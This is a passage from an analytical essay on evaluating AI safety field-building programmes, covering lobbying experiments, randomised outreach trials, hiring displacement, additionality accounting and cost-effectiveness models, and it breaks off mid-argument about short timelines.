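Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, found a similar result in Michigan with phone calls about an anti-bullying bill. Callers told voters about the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator. Legislators assigned to receive calls from these voters were about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. The researchers aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls per legislator and found no sign that more calls had a bigger effect.

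Bergan (2015) describes the effect as independent of party, but an experiment on 148 legislators could easily miss a difference between parties. The difference for Republicans was statistically significant before the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested something closer to a policy briefing. Three lobbyists gave randomly chosen state legislators factual information about bills or budget items, such as how a programme worked and what it cost. The effects below are in percentage points and allow for differences between bills, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

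| Experiment | Contact | Sign of support | Control | Lobbied | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, South | Citizen advocate, in person | Cosponsoring a bill | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (−5.3 to 2.9) |
| 2016, North | College's lobbyist, by email | Tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (−4.1 to 1.3) |
| 2017, North | Same lobbyist, by email and post | Tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (−4.2 to 2.4) |
| 2018, North | Head of a trade association, by email | Tweet | 0% | 0% | 0.0 |

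None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect. The published standard error for the last experiment is zero, which overstates the certainty of the result. Even when none of 96 lobbied legislators tweets, the true rate of tweeting could be as high as 3%.

In the southern experiment, a legislative staffer gave the same information to other legislators, who supported 26.7% of the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that the information was persuasive when it came from a source legislators trusted. But by chance, two popular bills were assigned disproportionately to the staffer, and adjusting for this reduces the estimated effect from about 10 points to 4, with an interval from −2 to 10. An earlier experiment with the same staffer found an increase of about 5 points. Together, the two results make it plausible that a trusted source has an effect, but the newer experiment does not establish this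 on its own.

Bergan's campaigns and these briefings differed in several ways, any of which could explain the contrast. Voters can remove a legislator from office, and their messages show local opinion, which a lobbyist's fact sheet usually doesn't. Butler and Nickerson tested the effect of such evidence in New Mexico by surveying 10,690 residents and sending the results for each district to a random half of the legislature. According to the abstract quoted by the Washington Monthly, legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents. Camp and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a call from an interest group's staff made no difference, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did.

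The experiments also measured different outcomes. A legislator who is present for a vote usually has to take a side, so a small push can change the result, but legislators don't have to cosponsor a bill or tweet about a budget item. Still, in another experiment cited by Camp and colleagues, lobbying raised public support on social media by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the legislator's staff out to dinner. This suggests that lobbying can influence legislators' tweets, and that the setting matters.

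ControlAI's messages to representatives are closer to Bergan's campaigns and its briefings are closer to the lobbyists' work, but neither comparison justifies applying the measured effects to AI. Members of Congress receive far more mail than legislators in New Hampshire, so three emails would probably go unnoticed. *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, based on a survey of state legislators, found that receiving more messages did not affect their responsiveness on prominent issues and reduced it on less prominent ones. Camp and colleagues tested lobbying only on proposals that were already largely final, so a briefing that introduces a lawmaker to an issue before anyone has drafted a bill might have a larger effect.

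### Trials that outreach organisations could run

An organisation could test advertising by promoting a video in randomly chosen regions, then comparing course sign-ups, messages to representatives or survey answers there with those in other regions. As with random encouragement, the measured effect would be small, because most people in the chosen regions would never watch the video.

People in the same region tend to resemble one another, so 500 answers from one region contain less information than 500 from all over the country. With m answers per region, the equivalent number of independent answers is

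total answers / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between regions. With 40 regions, 500 answers in each and a ρ of 0.01, the 20,000 answers are worth about 3,300. If half of people agree with a statement, the trial could reliably detect a difference of 4.8 points. If the answers were independent, it could detect 2 points. Surveying an unlimited number of people in the same 40 regions would only bring the 4.8 down to about 4.4, so it would be better to add regions. Videos also spread online, which makes this design more suitable for paid promotion than for an ordinary YouTube channel.

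Organisations with mailing lists can run much cheaper trials. Hahrie Han, a political scientist whose work Magee reviews, randomly varied the emails that a healthcare group sent to its 3,750 members. Of the members sent a standard email, 3.7% signed a pledge, compared with 11.0% of those sent an email quoting their own earlier survey answers. An AI safety organisation could run the same kind of trial, measuring how many recipients enrol in a course or write to lawmakers. It would learn which of its emails worked better, but not what its mailing list achieved overall.

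An organisation could test its briefings with a randomised waiting list. Suppose it listed 279 lawmakers, as many as ControlAI had briefed by March 2026, and randomly chose half to meet first. Before meeting the rest, it would compare how many in each half had signed a statement, asked a parliamentary question or backed a bill. If 10% of the lawmakers still waiting had done so, the organisation could reliably detect an increase of about 10 percentage points. Lawmakers who refused a meeting would still be counted in their assigned group.

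All three of Camp and colleagues' lobbying partners accepted random assignment, though campaigners may doubt that a working lobbyist would. Kalla and Broockman worked with a political organisation that was seeking meetings with 191 US congressional offices on behalf of local donors. The organisation randomly varied whether it told each office that these people had donated. Magee reports that senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times more often when it did.

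An organisation that can't randomise can still record each lawmaker's position before the first meeting, using votes, speeches and signatures. It can then check again on a date fixed in advance, with blind coding. This would show how many of ControlAI's coalition members had already called superintelligence a threat. Like any before-and-after comparison, it would not show why the others changed their minds.

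### When a few legislators decide, or talk to each other

Campaigners are least willing to randomise contact with the most influential legislators. Camp and colleagues had to leave party leaders out of one experiment because the lobbyist needed to contact all of them, and another experiment left out chamber leaders and the heads of key committees. The results therefore apply mainly to ordinary members. If a committee chair alone decides whether a bill gets a hearing, the average effect of lobbying on other members may be a poor guide to the bill's chances.

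Even a large effect on votes may not change whether a bill passes. In a chamber of 100 where 45 members support a bill, raising support by 12 points would pass it. With 30 supporters, the bill would still fail, and with 55 it would have passed anyway.

Legislators also discuss issues with one another. Suppose the first half of a briefing campaign raises support by 12 points among the lawmakers it reaches, and they persuade enough colleagues to raise it by 8 points among those not yet briefed. Comparing the two groups would show an effect of 4 points, even though the campaign has raised support by an average of 10. In three experiments, Camp and colleagues randomised which bills each legislator had a meeting about. This design has a related problem, because a meeting about one bill can make the legislator more or less interested in the next.

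Evaluators can reduce this problem by randomising whole groups whose members rarely talk to people in other groups. Magee describes a trial of community organising against under-age drinking that covered 15 communities in Minnesota and Wisconsin, so neighbours could influence one another without biasing the comparison. Evaluators of a campaign aimed at US state legislatures could randomise states, but with at most 50 states they could detect only large effects.

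No comparable group exists for a single minister or a national parliament. An evaluator would have to work from emails, diaries and interviews, as in the theory-based evaluation that HM Treasury recommends. For the Canadian hearings, the evaluator could start by checking whether anyone had proposed them before ControlAI first met with a committee member.

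## Effects on employers and other job seekers

An evaluator can use a well-run lottery to measure how a fellowship affected the people in the draw, but not whether it increased the number of people working on AI safety. A fellow may get a research job that she would not have got otherwise. If the employer would have hired someone equally good in her place, and that person now works in another field, AI safety has no more people than it would have had without the fellowship, an effect economists call displacement.

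In the invented fellowship, 20 of the 100 fellows work in AI safety because of the programme. If 12 of those 20 placements displaced an equally good hire, the field gains 8 people. As a formula,

gain to the field = N(p₁ − p₀)(1 − d) = 100 × (0.70 − 0.50) × (1 − 0.60) = 8.

N is the number of participants, p₁ is the share of them in AI safety work with the programme, and p₀ is the share who would have been in such work without it. The last term, d, is the share of the additional placements that displaced an equally good person, here 12 / 20 = 0.60. The result is very sensitive to d:

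| d | Gain if the effect on participants is 20 people | Gain if it is 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.10 | 18 | 9 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.60 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A programme that moves 10 people into jobs few others could do (d = 0.10) adds more to the field than one that moves 20 people into jobs many others could do (d = 0.60).

The value of d depends on what happens to the person who would otherwise have been hired. That person may take another safety job, which pushes a third person out of that one, and so on. The chain ends when somebody leaves the field or fills a job that would have stayed empty, and the field grows only in the second case. If the number of safety jobs is fixed and employers would fill them all anyway, d is 1 regardless of how good the training is.

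Displacement can also make a trial overstate a programme's effect. Suppose 200 applicants compete for 100 jobs that employers will fill regardless, and a lottery gives half of the applicants a fellowship. Without the fellowship, 50 people in each half would have got a job, but with it, 60 of the winners and 40 of the losers do. Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 20 percentage points, although the winners' chances have risen by only 10 and the field has no more people than before. A comparison with near-miss applicants has the same problem if they compete with fellows for the same jobs.

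### The official method in the UK

British officials call the part of an outcome that would not have happened otherwise its additionality. The Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014) explains how to calculate it for housing and local growth projects. The government has since withdrawn the Homes and Communities Agency guide as out of date, but MHCLG's *The Appraisal Guide*, a later guide from the housing ministry, has an annex on the same subject. The terms carry over to AI safety fairly easily:

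| Term | Meaning in the 2014 guide | Example for a fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Deadweight | What would happen without the intervention | Fellows who would have entered the field anyway |
| Leakage | Benefits to people outside the target area or group | Fellows who use their training in another field |
| Displacement | Gains offset by losses elsewhere in the target area | A fellow gets a job that another safety researcher would have had |
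| Substitution | A firm swaps one activity for a similar one to get public support | An organisation takes a funded fellow instead of hiring a junior researcher |
| Multiplier | Further jobs, spending or income that follow from the first | A fellow founds an organisation and hires people |

An appraiser starts with the gross effect, subtracts leakage, displacement and substitution, then adds the multiplier effects. The appraiser does the same for the reference case (the world without the intervention) and subtracts that total from the first. For the invented fellowship, with displacement of 60% in both cases, this gives 70 × 0.4 − 50 × 0.4 = 28 − 20 = 8, the same answer as the formula.

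Leakage and multipliers each add a factor to the calculation. If 10% of the 20 additional placements were outside AI safety, and every four of the remaining net gains led to one more, the fellowship would add 20 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 1.25 = 9 people.

The Homes and Communities Agency ranks the evidence an appraiser can use for these terms. It prefers an investigation of the project itself, followed by values from earlier evaluations, adjusted for differences in place and policy. It accepts default values only if the appraiser can defend them. Nobody seems to have measured d for an AI safety programme, so an evaluator would have to borrow a value from another field or guess.

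### Job seekers who were not offered help

The best evidence on displacement comes from France, where the employment ministry paid private agencies to help unemployed young graduates find work. The agencies' caseworkers had about 30 clients each instead of the usual 120, and helped with CVs, vacancies and interviews. An agency received up to €2,100 per person: a third when the person joined, a third when they got a contract of at least six months, and the rest if they still had the job six months later. These payments did not depend on whether the person would have found work without the agency's help.

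In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned each of 235 areas a share of eligible job seekers to be offered help: none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all. They then randomly chose which job seekers in each area would get the offer. The areas where nobody got an offer show how job seekers fared without competition from programme participants.

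J-PAL, a network of economists who run randomised trials, gives these results after eight months:

| Comparison | Difference in long-term employment |
|---|---|
| Offered help, against others in the same areas | +2.5 points |
| Not offered help, against areas with no programme | −2.1 points |
| Offered help, against areas with no programme | About +0.4 points, not significant |
| Not offered help in the most competitive job markets, against areas with no programme | −7.7 points |

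An ordinary trial would have included only the first comparison and shown a gain of 2.5 points. Most of that gap existed because the programme had made things worse for the people without an offer.

The programme had a small net effect on people offered help, but a larger one on the 35% who enrolled. If the 2.5 points came entirely from those who enrolled, they did about 7 points better than untreated job seekers nearby, or 5 points better than they would have done with no programme in the area. The other 65% got no help but faced the same extra competition, so they presumably lost about 2 points. The average effect across everyone offered help is 0.35 × 5.0 − 0.65 × 2.1, or about 0.4 points. Even the gains for those offered help had disappeared after twelve months.

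The size of the displacement is uncertain. In an earlier presentation of the experiment, Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) put the loss to untreated job seekers at 0.9 points, with a standard error of 1.1. Men lost 3.9 points, while women had no loss. By their rough calculation at the time, participants gained about twice as many jobs as others lost, or a d of about 0.5. But the published paper concludes that the programme "seems to have had very little net benefits". Neither version includes losses to people outside the eligible group, such as older graduates who wanted the same jobs.

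French graduates looking for their first stable job resemble fellows more than the disadvantaged trainees in the American trials did, but the agencies mainly helped people win jobs that already existed. A fellowship does something similar when it gives people connections and a stronger CV, which MATS alumni often named as benefits. A fellowship that teaches rare skills may enable people to do work that nobody else was available to do, which would lower its d, provided that an employer wants those skills and has room for another person.

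### Whether AI safety is short of people

In April 2026 a fieldbuilder reviewed about three years of posts and documents on hiring in AI safety and estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would graduate from research programmes that year. 80,000 Hours counted more than a thousand people working full time in the field in 2025, and other organisers speak of a few thousand researchers. One year's graduates could therefore equal a large part of the existing workforce. Some will return to their studies or do another fellowship, but the field would have to grow very fast to employ the rest.

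MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that the main limit on technical organisations was a shortage of senior staff. Each senior person can supervise only a few juniors, so even organisations with money hire only people who need little supervision. Internal headcount limits also held back hiring at some large organisations. MATS describes the results as impressions from interviews rather than a quantitative study.

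Organisers who were starting a residency for generalists (people who run programmes and projects rather than do research) said that, in their experience, research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts often attract hundreds of applications but at most five suitable ones. They had an obvious interest in reporting a shortage, but their account fits other reports that operations posts are hard to fill.

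| Type of job | What the accounts suggest | Likely displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Junior research | Many qualified applicants, too few supervisors | High |
| Senior research and research management | Few people with enough experience | Low |
| Operations and programme management | Many applicants, few whom employers consider suitable | Low, though job seekers dispute the standard |
| Policy | Little recent public evidence | Unknown |

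Job seekers doubt that employers are short of applicants. Recent interviews covered 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people involved in hiring. One organisation reported 670 applications for a single post, and one hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready for the next stage. Yet some posts stay unfilled for months, and one senior applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

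Employers had reason to be cautious. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. The professionals had mostly come forward after reading an earlier article about hiring problems, so they are probably more frustrated than most applicants. But a long vacancy can result from a slow or strict hiring process as well as from a lack of good candidates.

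Whether a fellow displaces another candidate depends on what the employer would otherwise have done, even if that would have been a mistake. Suppose an organisation would rather leave a post empty than hire a professional from outside the field who could do it well. A fellow who takes the job then adds a person to the field, because the outsider would not have been hired. Persuading the organisation to change its hiring standard might be a cheaper way to add someone.

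Funders have argued that talent gaps persist despite the many applicants. A grantmaker then at Coefficient Giving said that important institutions were competing for a small pool of people, and that he often had fewer names to give them than he would have liked. He explained that employers want people who can be useful immediately, and many capable people lack the training and context for that. Fellowships can supply both, and he credited one with starting his own career.

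This is a good argument for training in general, but the interviews suggest that employers lack senior people, and a three-month fellowship for beginners can't supply them. Beginners eventually become senior researchers if someone employs them in the meantime. Fellowships also take up senior people's time. MATS needed about 100 mentors for 120 fellows in summer 2026, and some of those mentors might otherwise have supervised employees. However, MATS staff say that several mentors learned to lead research by taking part.

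Training managers could have a much larger effect than training beginners. If an organisation has money for four more junior researchers but nobody to supervise them, one additional manager could create five jobs, including the manager's own. A programme that trained ten beginners for the same organisation might create none.

The people MATS interviewed expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years as AI systems did more of it. Experienced engineers were already using AI tools more effectively, because they recognised bad code that juniors accepted. If demand does fall, displacement among junior researchers will increase. MATS had not formally checked how accurate its similar 2024 report had proved.

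All this evidence comes from a small group of people. The 2026 review's author, who had been in AI safety for only four months, warns that it relies heavily on posts by MATS staff and Coefficient Giving grantmakers. None of the sources give figures on how often employers had an equally good second choice.

### Gains that a count of extra hires misses

The Homes and Communities Agency counts an activity as additional if it happens earlier, on a larger scale or to a higher standard because of the intervention. MATS likewise says its main aim is to speed up careers. If the 50 fellows who would have entered AI safety anyway started six months sooner, they would add 25 years of work in total, about as much as the 8 additional people would do in three years.

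Displacement can also reduce this gain. If equally good people would otherwise have held 60% of those jobs for the six months, the field gains only 10 years of work. In France, the faster starts came partly at the expense of other job seekers.

Fellowships can also save employers time. Screening 670 applications at five minutes each takes about 56 hours, before any interviews. The employers MATS interviewed most trusted direct experience of working with someone, or a reference from a researcher whose judgement they knew. A fellowship can supply such a reference, so it can benefit employers even if every fellow would have found a safety job without it.

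But applying to fellowships also takes time. If the 2,203 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 each spent four hours on it, they spent about 8,800 hours competing for 126 offers. When employers rely on fellowships to choose candidates, equally good applicants who haven't done one are at a disadvantage. Some employers suggested four-week work trials, which would assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. If screening is the main benefit of fellowships, these trials might provide it with fewer resources.

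A programme also adds value when its fellows are better matches for their jobs than the people they displace. The formula gives those 12 placements no value because it treats the displaced people as equally good. If each of the 12 fellows does 20% more useful work than the person they displaced, they add the equivalent of 2.4 people, and the total gain rises from 8 to 10.4. An employer may also hire a worse person because of a prestigious fellowship, which would make the adjustment negative.

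The largest gains may come from new organisations. MATS reports that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 founded one. Suppose a founder who would otherwise have left the field hires ten people, six of whom would have worked in AI safety anyway. The organisation adds five people to the field: the founder and the other four hires. The gain is smaller if its donors would otherwise have paid for other AI safety jobs.

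### When fellows go into capabilities work

The Homes and Communities Agency advises appraisers not to ignore effects outside the target group. In AI safety, some of these effects may be harmful. Clay found that 4.5% of fellowship alumni were at frontier AI companies without an explicit safety role, and a reader of the grantmaker's article cited MATS data showing 10% of MATS alumni in capabilities work. Another reader thought the return on talent programmes might be negative if they recruit for Anthropic.

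An evaluator should apply the same two corrections to these jobs. Some of the alumni would have gone into capabilities work even without a fellowship. If they hadn't taken the jobs, the companies might have hired equally good engineers, so here displacement reduces the harm.

Suppose the invented fellowship leads four fellows into capabilities jobs they would not otherwise have taken. If 90% of those placements displace an equally good engineer, the programme adds 0.4 capabilities workers. A capabilities worker would then have to do 20 times as much harm as a safety worker does good to cancel out the 8 safety workers gained. If half of the placements displace someone, the programme adds two capabilities workers, and the figure falls to four times. People who disagree about how dangerous capabilities research is could therefore judge the same programme differently even if they agreed on how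 many workers it added to each field.

The same calculation applies to the jobs people leave. A fellowship that persuades an engineer to leave capabilities research slows that research only if their employer can't easily replace them.

### What to ask employers

A trial like the French one would be hard to run in AI safety because people apply for jobs in other cities and countries, so there are few separate labour markets to randomise. Evaluators can instead ask employers about each hire. The auditor of the 17 talent programmes suggested giving hiring managers a very short survey each time they fill a post, with questions about the other finalists and what the manager would have done if the successful applicant had not applied.

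| Measure | How to collect it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next-best candidate | Save the final scores before making an offer | Scores predict later performance only roughly |
| The employer's alternative | Ask whether they would have hired the runner-up, searched again, left the post empty or dropped it | Employers may overrate the person they chose |
| Time to fill | Record the dates of the advert, the first suitable application and the accepted offer | A slow process can look like a shortage |
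| Re-advertised posts | Keep copies of job adverts and ask why each search failed | Employers may repost a job after changing it |
| The runner-up's next job | Check public profiles a year later | The runner-up may have displaced someone else |

The date of the first suitable application helps to distinguish a shortage of suitable applicants from slow hiring as the cause of a long vacancy. If that application arrives after a week and the employer makes an offer six months later, more applicants would not have helped much.

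The auditor found only one organisation, 80,000 Hours, that comes close to providing this kind of evidence. It reported 15 headhunting placements in which the employer hired someone it was not otherwise considering. 80,000 Hours therefore probably changed who got these jobs, but this does not show that the employers' other candidates were worse.

Suppose an evaluator of the invented fellowship asks about all 70 fellows in AI safety jobs:

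| What the employer would otherwise have done | Hires |
|---|---|
| Hired an equally good runner-up | 42 |
| Hired a weaker runner-up | 10 |
| Left the post empty | 12 |
| Not created the post | 6 |

The estimate of d is 42 / 70 = 0.60, so 8 of the 20 additional placements are a gain to the field. If the weaker runners-up for 10 of the hires would have done 80% as much useful work, those 10 hires add the equivalent of only 2 people. Counting them as 2 lowers the share of hires that add to the field from 28 / 70 to 20 / 70, and the gain from 8 people to the equivalent of 5.7.

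The estimated gain would be higher if some runners-up filled safety jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty. If 14 of the 42 did so, only 28 of the 70 hires displaced someone from the field, so d would be 0.40 and the gain would be 12 people.

Employers can't tell the evaluator which 20 of the 70 fellows needed the programme to get into the field. The calculation assumes that d is the same for those 20 as for the other 50. It may well be higher for the 20, since they were probably weaker candidates, with more applicants of similar ability. If fellows had also been asked how likely they were to enter the field without the programme, the evaluator could give more weight to hires of those who thought it unlikely.

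A recruiter with many vacancies could test whether access to alumni helps employers by randomly choosing half of the vacancies and sending those employers a list of suitable alumni. If employers normally fill 50% of such posts within three months, about 90 vacancies in each half would be enough to reliably detect an increase to 70%. The recruiter would have to check where the alumni would otherwise have applied, because drawing them away from the other half of the vacancies would make the lists look more useful than they are.

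## Cost models and the value of a better evaluation

A funder who knows that the invented fellowship adds 8 people to AI safety still has to decide whether 8 people are worth the price. A cost model helps by multiplying the programme's effect by the value of each additional person's work, then dividing by the cost:

value per dollar = N(p₁ − p₀)(1 − d) × q × T / C

The terms before q give the gain to the field after displacement. The variable q is the quality of an additional person's research compared with a standard researcher's. T is the number of years they stay, with later years counting for less, and C is the full cost.

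Suppose the fellowship costs $2 million and each additional person stays for five years. A year of research loses 20% of its value for every year it is delayed, so the five years count as 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 = 3.36. Suppose also that each of them does half as much useful research as an experienced researcher.

| What the model counts | Research years | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| All 70 placements, five years each | 350 | $5,700 |
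| Only the 20 who needed the fellowship | 100 | $20,000 |
| Only the 8 who did not displace anyone | 40 | $50,000 |
| The same 8, with later years discounted | 26.9 | $74,000 |
| The same 8, adjusted for quality | 13.4 | $149,000 |

The last cost is 26 times the first, though the fellowship is the same. Because the model multiplies its inputs, an error in any one of them directly affects the answer. If 60 fellows would have entered the field anyway instead of 50, every cost below the first row would double. The programme's cost can also be wrong, for example if the organisers leave out unpaid mentors' time.

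Adjustments in real models are similarly large. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge 10% of their income to charity, estimates that an average pledger donates $100,000 before retiring. It then discounts this for time, the effectiveness of the charities and what people would have given anyway, and credits itself with about $15,000 per pledge.

### What a new researcher cost at AI Safety Camp

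Arb Research's 2024 assessment of AI Safety Camp estimated that 5 to 10% of participants had become safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 each. These ranges are consistent with a cost of about $1,200 to $1,500 per participant. The assessment did not estimate the value of the research.

The cost per researcher depended heavily on Arb's judgement of who had needed the camp. In its group of 101 participants, 5 to 10% is only five to ten people. If Arb had credited the camp with five researchers and then decided that two of them had not needed it, the cost per researcher would have risen by two thirds.

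The camp commissioned Arb's assessment and had an interest in a low figure. A funder today should also treat the figure as a historical estimate, because the field was much smaller when those camps ran and newcomers had fewer other ways to enter it.

### The Center for AI Safety's models

The Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building non-profit, went further in 2023 and modelled the value of the research itself, measured in quality-adjusted research years. One unit is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making AI systems hard to fool with misleading inputs). The programme's benefit is the difference between a participant's career total with the programme and without it.

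The Center for AI Safety's introduction to the models gives these results:

| Programme | Cost | Research years added | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
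| Prize for detecting hidden behaviour in AI models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The best programme in the table appears about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the worst. The estimates also changed a great deal as the modellers added inputs. The estimate for undergraduate stipends started at 560 research years per $1 million, rose to 2,600 and then 18,000 as they added career prospects and research topics, and fell to 340 once they accounted for productivity, people leaving the field and the discount on later work.

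The modellers based their inputs on surveys of practitioners and the views of the center's staff. Surveying practitioners about what a programme probably did is quite different from surveying participants about their careers, or checking their publications. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) is frank about this, and describes most assumptions as second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought". The inputs for the prize, workshop and social event came from these sources:

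| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Attendance at the social event | A very rough count of people who stayed more than five minutes |
| Value of different researchers | Judgement: a professor counts as 10 scientists, an engineer or PhD student as a tenth of one |
| Ability | Set to the average for everyone |
| Change in research topics | Practitioners' beliefs, adjusted by the modellers for consistency |
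| 20% annual discount | An argument from how quickly new research topics grow |

The attendance figure is an engagement metric. The model's figures imply roughly 300 to 350 attendees, and that each person who stayed more than five minutes added nearly half a research year on average. This makes the event about 170 times as cost-effective as the center's benchmark of paying a very able scientist to do safety research for a year. The event was cheap, and slightly changing the interests of many professors could be worth a lot, but nobody measured whether their interests changed.

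The change assumed for the prize was small. The modellers believed that half of the research by participating scientists, professors and PhD students was already on the prize's topic, and that the prize would move 2% of their research towards it. Half of that 2% would have been on the topic anyway, so the topic's share would rise from 50% to 51%. If each researcher worked on only one topic, a simple comparison of two groups would need about 39,000 people in each to detect that change, but the prize had only a little over 200 participants. The Center for AI Safety calls its method "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter" and recommends comparing participants' research records before and after a programme with those of a control population.

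The center ran all the programmes it scored except the student group and the Atlas Fellowship. This doesn't seem to have made all the results flattering, since its summer course, which it had discontinued, came second from last. The modellers had not discussed the Atlas figures with key organisers, who were too busy, but they say they leaned towards optimism when unsure about other people's programmes.

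The models are more useful for finding out why two people disagree. With a 20% annual discount, one research year today is worth as much as six research years in eight years' time, about when a student starting now might finish a PhD. According to the Center for AI Safety, someone who instead thinks research becomes 20% more valuable each year would accept 0.23 research years then in place of one today. The two could agree about everything a student programme achieves and still disagree about funding it. The discount doesn't change the ranking of the three professional programmes, because all three affect research that begins immediately.

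The choice of research topics matters even more. Plausible views about which topics are relevant can change a programme's estimated value by a factor of more than 1,000. Neither a better count of participants nor a randomised trial would settle that disagreement.

### A return of 5,500 to one

Newer cost models do not necessarily have better evidence behind them. In August 2026 Coefficient Giving announced about $13.1 million in grants to 28 organisations that help people into high-impact careers (*Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP*, 2026). The expected social return, weighted by grant size, averaged about 5,500 times the money spent. The funder had modelled about 85% of the grants and calls the estimates "early and uncertain".

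This is not an estimate for AI safety programmes, because the call also covered global health, farm animal welfare and climate. Of the 28 grants, 13 were not tied to any one cause, and most of the others overlapped with global health and development. The grantees include a vaccine-training programme and a master's course in health economics.

The return also measures benefit to people rather than financial gain. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* defines one unit of value as the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, and counts a year of healthy life as 100,000 units. A return of 5,500 therefore means a healthy year for about every $18 spent. The funder normally requires a return of at least 2,000. To apply this scale to an AI safety fellowship, a modeller would also need to estimate how much illness, death or lost income each additional researcher prevents.

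The average return of 5,500 would fall below 2,000 only if the true benefits were less than about 36% of the modelled ones. But counterfactual errors can be that large. In the invented fellowship, only 20 of the 70 placements (29%) depended on the programme, so a model that credited it with all 70 could report a return of 5,500 when the true return was about 1,600. There is no sign that Coefficient Giving made this mistake, but it gives no counterfactual adjustments alongside the average.

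Its forecasts of things that were easier to predict were far off. It had put a 25% chance on receiving more than 40 applications, and it received 474. It had also expected to give away about $5 million.

Coefficient Giving found that applicants varied widely in how they monitored outcomes, and was "considering an internal project" to set and share clearer standards. Basnak (2025), in *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Giving RFP*, had used nearly the same words 14 months earlier about variation in how organisations that raise money for charities estimated counterfactual impact.

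Some work did begin between the two announcements. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (March 2026) lists research to improve counterfactual estimates among the work the organisation had started and wanted to expand, but only for charitable giving. It offers careers organisations help with monitoring and evaluation, and still lists the value of different career changes as an open question.

*Measuring Counterfactual Impact in Effective Giving*, a Rethink Priorities study that its staff were due to present with Coefficient Giving in August 2026, shows why shared methods matter. It uses data from 22 organisations. Among those with roughly similar surveys, about 60% of the difference in counterfactual estimates came from the method. If one organisation claims that 70% of its donations are additional and another claims 40%, and they are typical in this respect, only about 12 of the 30 points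 reflect a real difference between their donors. Careers organisations probably find it harder to agree on a method, since they must also decide which jobs count and how much each is worth.

Coefficient Giving has compared some of its giving forecasts with later results. It predicted that grants from the 2025 call would raise about 4.3 times their cost after adjustments, and ten grantees have since reported about 5 times. The comparison is a useful check on how much the grantees raised, but a weaker one on how much of that money was additional, because the reported results also depend on counterfactual adjustments.

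### How much an answer is worth

A better evaluation costs money too, and it is only worth buying if it could change a decision. Take a hypothetical $10 million grant with a 60% chance of producing $20 million of value and a 40% chance of producing $4 million. If the funder makes the grant now, the expected net value is

0.60 × 20 + 0.40 × 4 − 10 = $3.6 million.

A funder who knew the outcome beforehand would make the grant only if it was good, for an expected net value of 0.60 × (20 − 10) = $6 million. This is $2.4 million more than the funder can expect from making the grant without knowing the outcome, so $2.4 million is the most the funder should pay for any evaluation. Economists call this amount the expected value of perfect information. It equals the 40% chance of a bad grant multiplied by the $6 million that a bad grant loses.

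If the funder has spent half the money before the results arrive, and value is proportional to spending, an evaluation can prevent only half of that loss, so the ceiling falls to $1.2 million.

No real study is perfect. Suppose one can only label a programme good or bad, and is equally likely to be right in either case:

| How often the study is right | Value before any spending | Value if half is already spent |
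|---|---|---|
| 70% | $0 | $0 |
| 75% | $0.30 million | $0.15 million |
| 80% | $0.72 million | $0.36 million |
| 90% | $1.56 million | $0.78 million |
| 100% | $2.40 million | $1.20 million |

A study that is right 70% of the time has no value here because it would not change the funder's decision. The funder starts out fairly optimistic, so even after a bad result, making the grant would still be slightly better than not making it. At these odds, a study has to be right more than about 71% of the time to have any value.

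Weak evidence is worth more to a funder who is nearly indifferent about making a grant. If the chance of a good outcome were 40% instead of 60%, the grant's expected net value would be only $0.4 million. Even a study that was right 65% of the time would then be worth about $0.9 million, because a bad result would change the decision.

Basnak describes a funding policy that follows similar reasoning. When a proposal promised only a marginal return, her team preferred projects where it could learn within one or two years whether they might do much better. It was also more willing to fund cheap experiments, such as a $20,000 grant to test fundraising in Turkey. Running a project that small can be the cheapest way to find out whether it works.

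### Short timelines

Part of Ryan Kidd's objection to a lottery at MATS was that results take 6 to 18 months, which is a long time if very powerful AI is near. He is right that a funder shouldn't delay a grant to wait for results. Suppose the value of the hypothetical grant falls by 20% for every year of delay, the discount the Center for AI Safety used. A good grant made a year from now would produce $16 million, so waiting for perfect information would have an expected net value of 0.60 × (16 − 10) = $3.6 million, the same as making the grant today without any information. Waiting a year for a real study would be worth less because its information would be imperfect, and so would waiting 18 months, even for perfect information.

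An evaluation that runs alongside the programme avoids this loss, but some of the money is gone before it reports. If the funder spends the $10 million evenly over two years and can stop at any time, the ceiling depends on when the results arrive:

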